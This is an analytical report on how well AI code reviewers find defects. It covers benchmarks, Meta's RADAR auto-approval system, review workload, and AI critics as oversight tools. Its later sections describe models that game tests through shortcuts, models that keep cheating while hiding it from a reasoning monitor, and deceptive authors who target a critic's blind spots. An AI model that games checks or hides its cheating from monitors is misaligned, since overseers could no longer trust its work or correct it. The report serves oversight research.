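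Two specialised security tools had opposite effects on recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it posted no findings on changes where the ordinary reviewer had found the flaw. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the changes it completed, but posted 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the findings were correct, so the test doesn't show which tool would be more useful to developers.

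The models in this test were told to look for security flaws. A general reviewer that also covers performance, style and ordinary bugs would probably find fewer of those flaws.

### Replaying incidents at Datadog

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested Codex on changes that had contributed to real incidents. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the company reconstructed the original pull requests, had Codex review them, and asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether the feedback would have made a difference. They said it would have in more than 10 cases, or about 22% of those examined, which implies around 50 incidents were examined.

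All of these changes had passed review at Datadog, so even 22% would be valuable. Incidents are also a better guide to harm than a list of bugs that may never have affected anyone. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, and a warning looks much more convincing in hindsight. At the time, the change's author would have had to pick it out from Codex's other comments, believe it and act on it before merging. The account doesn't include the number of other comments or how many were wrong.

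It is also a customer story on the seller's own website, published in January 2026, and doesn't name the model Codex ran on. The result suggests that a reviewer from that period could catch some serious faults that people had missed, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many incidents a firm would avoid.

### Recall and computing budget

Some misses happen because the reviewer stops too early. Trębacz and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by varying how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use for a review. They tested it on issues that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe issues even with a small fraction of the tokens (units of text) that a model had used to write the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

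This supports the hope that finding a fault takes less effort than producing faultless work. But recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex's code, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. A low-budget review may therefore be least adequate for the kind of code that firms are producing in the largest quantities.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that the test contains only issues people had already identified, so if a reviewer uses extra time to find something new, the test can't show whether the finding is correct. An earlier model had also found each of these issues, so the curves show how efficiently a model finds bugs that a similar model found before. Any kind of bug that OpenAI's review models consistently miss would be absent from the test.

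Extra computation made more difference in CRBugBench, whose bugs came from people. Recall for GPT-5.6 luna rose from about 36% at the lowest effort setting to 57% at the highest, which cost 23 times as much. Asking for a more comprehensive review raised recall by up to 5.8% and cost only about 10% more, though it barely helped Opus 5, which already searched further before finishing.

### Estimating the defects nobody found

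None of these tests includes defects that nobody has found. Two reviews of the same code can give a rough estimate of their number. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 defects, reviewer B finds 20, and 12 of them are the same. B has found 12 of A's 30 defects, or 40%. If B also finds 40% of all the defects in the code, its 20 defects imply a total of

N = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

Between them, the reviewers have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different defects, so about 12 remain unfound. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls it the Lincoln–Petersen estimator and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections.

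The estimate assumes that the reviewers are independent, so that B is as likely to find a defect that A missed as one that A found. This assumption does not hold if the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the code also contains 25 defects that neither reviewer can recognise, perhaps because they violate a business rule that nobody wrote down. Both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 75, with 37 defects unfound.

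The error can be much larger with real models. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 sol found 202 flaws and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. The formula gives

N = (202 × 148) / 144 ≈ 208

Together the two models found 206 of the 265 flaws. By the estimate they missed about two, but they missed 59. These two models are closely related, but even all eight models together missed 23 flaws. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed fewer than one. A team that ran two similar reviewers and saw their findings match would be badly wrong to conclude that few flaws remained.

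The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks mainly for security flaws and the other for performance problems, their lists will overlap very little even if together they have found nearly everything. False positives have the same effect if each reviewer reports different ones. A person and a machine are less likely to miss the same problems than two related models are, so they make a better pair, provided the person finishes reviewing before seeing the machine's comments.

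### Which defects reviewers miss most

Automated reviewers rarely raise the design problems that people raise. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the four products had low pass rates on comments about design and documentation, and between 7.9% and 27.0% on those about maintainability. They did better on comments about incorrect behaviour and unusual inputs. In one case, a human reviewer had asked an author to detect a computing environment the same way the rest of the project did. The author's version wasn't wrong in itself, so a reviewer needed to know the project's conventions to object to it.

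The evidence on design is weaker than these figures suggest. Most of c-CRAB's tests check the text of the code, so they penalise a reviewer that proposes a different but equally good design. The tests built from bugs hardly cover design, because their makers exclude comments about style and reorganising code. A reviewer could therefore do very well on CRBugBench and still approve changes that make a codebase steadily harder to maintain.

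Bugs that depend on several parts of a system are also hard to find, and the evidence for this is stronger. In CRBugBench, the odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times higher if it was visible in the changed lines, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change. In Yang and colleagues' test, the models found 69.6% of flaws that involved one file, but 38.5% of those that involved five or more. One such flaw was in Wasmtime, which runs programs in a sealed environment. A change altered which table numbering a function expected, but code elsewhere kept using the old numbering, so the function could access the wrong table.

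Giving models access to the other files doesn't solve this on its own. In CRBugBench, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched. Only about 8% of their steps ran any code, although running it would sometimes have exposed the bug.

None of the tests has a separate category for violations of domain rules, such as how a business calculates refunds. The closest evidence is that in Yang and colleagues' test, models found 51.5% of logic errors on average, compared with 73.1% of memory errors. Logic errors are the closer match because whether logic is wrong often depends on what the program is supposed to do, while using memory after releasing it is wrong in any program. About a third of the logic errors came from V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, which was the hardest project for the models. The gap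 remained without V8, though it was less certain for some models.

When a reviewer doesn't know what the code should do, it may rely on the author's account. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a comment in the code both stated the intended behaviour, but the code didn't implement it. Every model in the test endorsed the faulty condition. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

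## Outcomes when automated review replaces human review

When an automated reviewer only comments, a person can still catch the faults it misses. If it can also approve changes, those faults go straight into the codebase.

Suppose automated review misses 30% of serious faults, human review misses 50%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 15%. If 500 of every 10,000 changes contain a serious fault, dropping human review lets another 75 faults through. If only 10 do, it lets one or two more through. A firm would therefore drop human review first for changes it already expects to be safe.

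When an automated reviewer can approve changes, missed defects also matter more than false alarms, which is the reverse of the situation that leads firms to give up recall. A false alarm only sends the change to a person, who would have reviewed it anyway. Trębacz and colleagues likewise accept over-sensitive checks when they train OpenAI's models to write code, though not in the reviewer that developers see.

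### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that approves and merges some diffs without human review. RADAR first sorts diffs by where they came from.

| Source of the diff | What Meta checks about the source | Risk threshold | Does a language model review each diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that makes a fixed, mechanical edit | People approve the script once | None | No |
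| A script that uses a language model to write each edit | People review the script's set-up | Safest 20% by default | Yes |
| RACER, a coding agent that follows stored instructions called runbooks | No incidents, few reverts and few human rejections in the past 60 days | Safest 50% for trusted runbooks, 20% for others | Yes |
| An engineer | Role, experience and on-call duties | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

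Suppose RACER deletes a function that seems unused. RADAR checks the runbook's record and daily limit, then runs static checks. These send the diff to a person if it touches open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting rules, or code that needs extra reviewers.

A machine-learning model then gives the diff a Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident (a failure in a live service). With a 50% threshold, the diff continues only if its predicted risk is in the lower half.

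A language model then reads the code. It sorts each edit into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, or reports a risk signal, such as a bug, a security hole or a large structural change. It can approve the diff only if it finds no risk signal, every edit is in a safe category, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. After a final deterministic validation, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and a delay during which a person can still reject the diff, RADAR merges it.

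The confidence requirement is useful only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and Uber's reviewer was not. Adams and colleagues don't report how often RADAR's model is right when its confidence score is 8 or higher. The ban on risk signals may matter more, because a single risk signal is enough to stop the diff.

Engineers' diffs go through two steps. If a diff passes the first, its author can merge it immediately and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also passes a second, stricter step, nobody has to review it. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

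### Scale and a looser threshold

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs, merged 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. RACER was merging only about 3,000 diffs a week, so if the figures come from the same period, most of the diffs RADAR reviewed came from scripts and engineers. Diffs from the fixed scripts skip the language model. Adams and colleagues don't break the total down by source, so it is unclear how many diffs went through a language model.

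Meta also loosened the risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

The RADAR paper concludes that raising the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile didn't make RADAR less safe. But its figures for reverts (merged changes that somebody later undid) and incidents cover all the diffs RADAR ever reviewed, including those from before the threshold changed. A better test would look only at the newly admitted diffs, those between the two percentiles.

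### What the safety figures measure

Diffs that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the incident rate. But Meta had chosen these diffs because they looked safe, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents even if humans had reviewed them.

Adams and colleagues give an example for the risk score that shows how large this effect could be. Flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10,000 diffs cause 100 incidents, the 1,000 flagged diffs cause 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 cause 40, a rate of 0.44%. The unflagged diffs therefore have less than a thirteenth of the flagged diffs' incident rate, even if both groups get the same review.

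The gap for the safest half depends on how many incidents that half still causes.

| Share of all incidents caused by the safest half (illustrative) | Its incident rate, relative to the riskier half |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 |
| 5% | 1/19 |
| 2% | 1/49 |

RADAR's other checks also remove risky diffs, which would widen the gap. For example, a runbook with any incident in the past 60 days is not eligible. But the comparison group contains some low-risk diffs, which would narrow the gap. Selection could explain most or all of the difference.

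The gap is much larger for incidents than for reverts, which also fits this explanation, because Meta built the risk score mainly to predict incidents. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the diffs weren't randomly assigned and describe RADAR's diffs as "qualitatively different from the typical human-reviewed diff".

The denominator is a smaller problem. The rates cover all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, but it merged only 62% of them. People may have approved some of the rest, but an unmerged diff can't cause an incident. If none of the rest were merged, the rates for RADAR's merged diffs would be 1.6 times higher. If the comparison group also contains only merged diffs, the revert rate would then be just over half that of other diffs, and the incident rate about 1/31 of theirs.

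The best evidence that Meta lost little by dropping human review is an expert examination of all the incidents, described in a footnote. The footnote seems to mean that the experts judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Because hindsight usually makes a fault look easier to spot, this verdict is more credible than the opposite one would have been. But the experts were judging their own company's system, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

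### Testing what human review adds

Meta could measure what human review adds by taking diffs with similar risk scores that RADAR is ready to approve and sending a random half to a human reviewer before merging. If the two halves later differed in reverts or incidents by more than chance would explain, the difference would be due to the human review.

Such a test would need far fewer diffs to detect a difference in reverts than in incidents, because incidents are rarer. Suppose 1% of the diffs are reverted without human review and 0.8% with it. By a standard rule of thumb, Meta would need about 36,000 diffs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If human review halved an incident rate of 1 in 10,000, Meta would need about 480,000 in each group, so people would have to review about 480,000 diffs that RADAR is meant to exempt from human review.

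A different test would measure what the language model adds to the risk score. People could review a random sample of diffs with similar scores without seeing the model's verdicts. If they found as many faults in the diffs the model would approve as in those it would reject, the model would add little.

Meta could also audit a random sample of approved diffs, which would take less work. If careful reviewers found no serious faults in 1,000 of them, Meta could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% contained a serious fault that such reviewers could find. The risk for any one diff would be low, but about 1,000 of the 331,720 diffs that RADAR merged could still be faulty. The audit would also miss any fault that the reviewers couldn't see.

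### The "over 330%" reduction in time

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%" compared with human review. This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero.

The 330% figure may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer. If a RADAR diff took 10 hours, a human-reviewed one would then take 43, and the reduction would be 77%. If the figure instead means that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be 70%. The paper also reports that the time diffs spent waiting for review and in review fell by 35%, which is possible as stated.

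As with the cycle times at Atlassian and Beko, the comparison is between different kinds of changes. A person would probably also approve a simple deletion faster than a typical diff. RADAR almost certainly saves time, since its diffs don't have to wait for a human reviewer, but how much is uncertain.

### Review workload when agents write the code

Firms have a strong reason to let machines approve changes, because agents produce code faster than people can review it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth in its diffs per developer to agents.

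*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence of how this affects reviewers. It uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. This separates the effect of the tools from general trends if the firms would otherwise have developed similarly. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents increased pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. The number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

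Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new estimates, which cover 655 firms, in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
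| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Reviews seem to have slowed because reviewers found more to object to. Larger changes don't explain the slowdown, since the first two rows imply that the average pull request grew by only about 6%. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without much thought, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The stable number of bug reports suggests that reviewers were catching many of the extra faults. But the paper has no data on incidents, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most.

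Automated reviewers had not removed the bottleneck. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms had adopted one, but people still did most of the reviewing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review didn't find it easier to keep up, although most thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

Other evidence suggests that reviews are becoming less thorough. In the same survey, 47% of developers said that since AI-assisted coding arrived, they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* also cites Faros AI, which sells developer analytics. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use and found that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. The comparison has no control group, so these increases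 include the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after AI agents were introduced. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, both there and among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so the agents probably weren't the cause. Without this control group, the change would have looked like complacency caused by the agents.

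*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that in public projects, agents' pull requests are reviewed less often than people's, though the gap is narrowing, and that agents' pull requests merged faster in every month studied. The comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty, so the agents' changes may have been easier.

The economic pressure to speed up review is considerable. In a simulation by Chen and Stratton that Woodruff describes, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps improving at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. These are model results, not reliable forecasts, but *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also concludes that human bottlenecks hold back the gains from AI, and estimates that AI is a poor substitute for the remaining human work. A firm can respond by making review better and faster, or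 just by letting a machine approve a larger share of changes. Woodruff points out that both would look the same on a chart of approval times.

### Reverts, repairs and outages at other firms

OpenAI has reported that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes. Trębacz and colleagues see this as a sign that the company's automated reviewer catches bugs that would otherwise have been missed. They give no figure or comparison group, and the models that write OpenAI's code were also improving, which could explain some of the drop. They also describe the reviewer as a support tool, so their claim is more about adding automated review than replacing human review.

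The software company Intercom is a closer parallel to RADAR. According to Rootly, which sells incident-management software, Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. Downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. Rootly credits Intercom's safeguards after deployment more than its AI review. Rootly has a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, but the figures can't rule it out because they cover the whole company, and people still approved about four fifths of the changes.

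According to LeadDev, a University of Chicago study found that companies using Cursor's coding agent by default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in reverts soon afterwards. This is some evidence that firms can merge more agent-written code without an obvious fall in quality. But the main comparison covered only 24 companies that used the agent and eight that didn't, and counting early reverts leaves out faults that take months to surface. The study also looked at the use of agents to write code rather than to approve it.

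The same distinction applies to the best-known outages linked to AI coding. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes internal documents that linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI assistance. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that AI-written code hadn't caused it.

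Neither side's account shows that an automated reviewer had approved the changes, so we can't tell from the outages whether machine approval is safe. An engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed also described outages caused by AI-generated code, but that account is also about who or what wrote the code. An investigator would need a record of who or what wrote and approved the change to say whether automated review had failed.

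### Who may approve a change

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Amazon responded by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. This means experienced people review the riskiest code, but it adds to the work of those with the least time to spare. If they have to approve too many changes, they may stop reading them carefully.

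When Anthropic launched its review tool in March 2026, it said the tool wouldn't approve pull requests and that approval was "still a human call". The company was already short of reviewers because code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites a June talk in which Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's Claude Code, said work was now piling up in verification, code review and security. A backlog in code review is consistent with people still approving changes, but it doesn't establish that they approve all of them.

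Other organisations have taken firmer positions. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a version of Linux, that require human review of every pull request. But StrongDM, a software company, instructs its coding agents that people must not review the code. Newman and colleagues also mention a mid-sized company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review grew just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review. That company seems to have changed who approves its code because it had too few reviewers, whereas Meta's rules at least base the decision on risk.

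Machine approval could also make the remaining human reviews harder by leaving reviewers less familiar with the code. By Woodruff's account, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, and reviewing is one of the ways they get to know it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said reviewing was their main way of understanding what was happening in the product, so they were reluctant to automate it fully. Adams and colleagues think Meta loses little knowledge now because RADAR handles unusually simple diffs, but they say this may change as RADAR takes on more.

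## What the evidence implies for AI critics in oversight

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI treat automated code review as a practical form of oversight, meant to catch severe faults, whether accidental or deliberate. It adds to other safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and actions. They argue that it is feasible because checking a change can take far fewer resources than writing it, and that it has to be convenient enough that people don't switch it off.

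The evidence mostly supports using AI critics to find ordinary bugs. Current AI reviewers find many faults that people missed, and developers act on a good share of their comments. But oversight of AI systems differs from ordinary code review. It has to catch rare and severe faults, the critic may share the weaknesses of the model it checks, that model could be trying to mislead it, and often nobody can run a test to check whether the critic is right.

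### The cost of higher recall

Firms favour precision so that developers keep reading the critic's comments. The posting rule implies that oversight needs high recall, because missing a severe fault can be far worse than raising a false alarm. But severe faults are rare, so a critic set to catch most of them will mainly flag sound work.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used 260 short Python functions to measure the trade-off between catching defects and flagging correct code. All of them passed the tests the auditing model could see, but 110 failed hidden tests. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight readings of each function, with any one serious objection enough to count, flagged 30.0% of the defective functions and 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty readings pooled from three model families flagged 48.2% of the defective functions and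 36.0% of the correct ones.

Suppose a critic with the eight-reading results checks 100,000 changes, of which 100 contain a severe fault. It would catch 30 of those and flag about 16,000 sound changes, so only about one flag in 530 would be right. People could not check that many flags carefully. A real critic might do worse, because Dong's functions were simple, or better, because their defects had already escaped the visible tests.

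Optimists can reply that people don't have to deal with every false alarm, because agents can. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had already written. The agents completed 51% of the chains on their own, and 59% when they received a message each time their work failed hidden tests and had one chance to repair it.

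Cuadron and Gupta then ran a test with two of the models in which they rejected some correct work at random. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 percentage points, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the code passing its tests. A firm could therefore set its critics for high recall, send their objections to agents first, and show people only the disputes that remain. However, in the main test the repairs added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain, and agents more often broke something that had worked before.

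Apart from the random rejections, the messages in that experiment came from reliable tests. Critics are much less reliable. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished code, half of it correct and half wrong, the models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

These results count against the hope that finding a fault is easier than producing faultless work, since the same ten models had completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so their faults were probably harder than average to notice. Recall is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. Every change in CRBugBench contained a bug, for example, so its results don't measure how often a model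 would have objected to sound changes.

### Critics that train the models they check

OpenAI also uses automated checks to score models' code during training, and the models learn to write code that scores well. Trębacz and colleagues keep these checks separate from the reviewer that developers see, because the two serve different purposes. A check used in training can be over-sensitive, since its false alarms don't waste a developer's time. It can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to work out what the developer wanted from an incomplete description.

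The team also worries about what a model would learn from a flawed checker. The model might become overly cautious, or adopt a style that the checker scores highly but developers dislike. If the same checker then reviewed the finished code, it would tend to approve the habits the model had learned from it.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, trained a model to write code, rewarding it when the code passed automated tests. Averaged over three benchmarks, 28.57% of the trained model's attempts passed the tests through a shortcut instead of a legitimate solution. The team then added a monitor that examined how the model had reached each answer and penalised shortcuts. Reviewers looked for new shortcuts during training, and the team updated the monitor to recognise them. The share of attempts that passed through a shortcut fell to 0.56%,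 and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

The improvement is large, but the team counted only the shortcuts that the monitor detected. The model had trained against that monitor, so any shortcuts it learned that the monitor missed would count as legitimate solutions. The true figure could therefore be higher than 0.56%.

The team saw a similar problem when it trained models to build web pages. Some judges scored a page from screenshots or source code, and models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser gave better results without the extra length. This supports the optimists, because a critic that observes what the code does is harder to game than one that only reads it.

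The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed checker stays adequate as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the checker. A critic's measured recall therefore goes out of date as the models it checks change, even if the critic stays the same. Having a critic that the writing model never trained against also helps. OpenAI only partly achieves this by separating training checks from deployed review, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code.

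### A model reviewing its own code

If a model doesn't know that a function behaves oddly in some situation, it may misuse the function and then overlook the mistake when it reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues take this risk seriously and also watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They can't directly measure either problem, so they base their judgement that the reviewer is similarly effective on code by Codex and by people on how often authors act on its comments. Authors do so 46% of the time for Codex's code and 53% for people's.

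The gap of 7 percentage points could have causes other than a weaker reviewer. People may give Codex different work from what they do themselves, or care less about improving code they didn't write. Even if the reviewer is somewhat worse on Codex's code, authors still found nearly half of its comments worth acting on.

But a small gap in acceptance could hide a large gap in recall. Suppose the human and Codex pull requests each contain 100 faults, and authors act on every correct comment and no others.

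| Illustrative numbers | Human code | Codex's code |
|---|---|---|
| Faults present | 100 | 100 |
| Correct comments, each on a different fault | 70 | 40 |
| Mistaken comments | 62 | 47 |
| Share of comments that authors act on | 53% | 46% |
| Recall | 70% | 40% |

The acceptance rates match OpenAI's, but the reviewer finds little more than half as many faults in Codex's code. In OpenAI's tests on known issues, recall was lower on Codex's code and fell faster there as the computing budget shrank, which points in this direction. The team doesn't report how often the reviewer comments on human pull requests, which would also help. The evidence supports the claim that the reviewer catches many of Codex's faults, but not that it checks Codex's code as well as people's.

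Other experiments suggest that a model can often find faults in its own work. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked each model to review code it had written, using 89 pieces with mathematically proven security flaws. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable. However, a model that called every piece vulnerable would have scored higher, because all 89 contained a flaw.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models reviewing their own code with models reviewing another model's code on 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the program, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

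| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 considerably improved its own programs when it reviewed them, though Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs more. GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse, breaking 13 that had worked and fixing only three. GPT-5.5, the weaker programmer, was a poor reviewer of Claude's work, at least when it could rewrite the code without testing it. A different model is therefore not always a better reviewer than the model that wrote the code, or even better than no reviewer.

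How a firm sets up the review also affects the results. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged the same code more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve an unsafe change. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. Firms can therefore avoid much of this bias by starting each review in a new session, although that won't help a model catch errors it lacks the knowledge to recognise.

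### How much a second model adds

In its first test, Sashiko found 53% of past kernel bugs and missed 47%. Suppose a second reviewer also misses 47%. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, both miss 0.47 × 0.47, or 22%, of the bugs. If they always miss the same bugs, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 47%. Between these extremes, the share that both miss depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

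share missed by both = 0.47² + ρ × 0.47 × 0.53

| Correlation between misses | Share of bugs that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 22% |
| 0.3 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 37% |
| 1 (identical) | 47% |

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude found 56 of the errors, one by GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 together, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. The correlation works out at nearly 0.6 for GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol, the closely related models in Yang and colleagues' security test.

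Some of this correlation has nothing to do with how companies train their models, because any two reviewers will tend to miss the hardest bugs. Song's results also don't establish that pairing different models is what helps. Two reviews by Claude found 64 errors, compared with the mixed pair's 85, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and chance could explain the gap. The benefit may therefore come mostly from adding a stronger reviewer. Song also used a program to match comments to errors and didn't check its accuracy by hand.

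Changing which objections count can reverse which AI critic catches more defects. In Dong's tests, when only serious objections counted, a model from the same company as the code's writer caught 26 percentage points fewer of the defects than a model from another company. When every objection counted, the same-company model caught 59.1% of the defects and the other model caught 34.5%, but the same-company model also flagged more of the correct code (34.0% against 19.3%).

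Shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often models make the same mistakes than chance would predict. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agreed on 91%, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also takes account of which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are.

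Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after adjusting for accuracy. These results are worrying for oversight, because people are likely to rely most on AI critics when models are too capable for people to check. But the results come from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and a critic searching a program for bugs has a rather different task.

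Later work also found that models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These models are also old, but the comparison suggests that adding a person provides a more independent judgment than adding another model.

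The optimists' best reply is that a second reviewer can be worth its cost without being fully independent. In the example, the first reviewer misses 47 of every 100 bugs. With a correlation of 0.3, the second reviewer catches 17 of those, leaving 30. A firm goes wrong mainly if it assumes independence and believes that only 22 remain.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate faults

Almost all the evidence from deployed reviewers concerns honest mistakes. The developers at Uber, Atlassian and the Linux kernel were trying to write working code, so a reviewer's recall on their bugs is an average over the mistakes they happened to make. An author who wanted a fault to survive review would choose one the reviewer was likely to miss.

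A critic's average recall on honest mistakes is a poor guide to how it would perform against an author trying to deceive it. Suppose honest mistakes are spread equally across ten kinds, and a critic misses 10% of the first nine kinds but 90% of the tenth. It misses 18% of honest mistakes overall. An author who knew about this weakness could make only mistakes of the tenth kind, and the critic would miss 90% of them. An author that is the same model as the critic might also be unusually good at predicting what the critic would miss.

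A model can learn to cheat without planning to deceive anyone. The Qwen Team's model learned shortcuts because the tests rewarded them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed it. If a critic starts to report fewer faults, the model it reviews may have improved or may have learned to hide them, and no one can tell which from the critic's records alone.

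Getting better at finding honest mistakes should also help critics find many deliberate ones, because a reviewer examines what the code does, and a security hole is equally dangerous whether or not somebody put it there on purpose. CriticGPT did well on bugs that people had planted, and Saunders and colleagues' critiques helped with deliberately misleading summaries. But people created those faults, and a capable model trying to deceive the critic could produce faults that are much harder to find.

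Trębacz and colleagues don't rely on code review alone, which is probably the strongest answer to the problem. A deliberate fault would also have to get past the monitors that watch the model's reasoning and actions. As with two reviewers, how much protection these add depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. Measuring that would require controlled tests in which a model tries to get faults past all the safeguards together, and records of ordinary code review can't replace those tests.

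### Judgements that nobody can test

Code suits AI critics unusually well, because people can run it and many bugs eventually become apparent. Even so, it can be unclear what the code should do. In Dong's tests, models from three families failed to flag 57 of the 110 defective functions in any reading. Two models later reviewed these cases and agreed that in 44 of them the written description left unclear what behaviour the hidden tests required. More capable critics might still have missed those defects, because the description lacked the information they needed.

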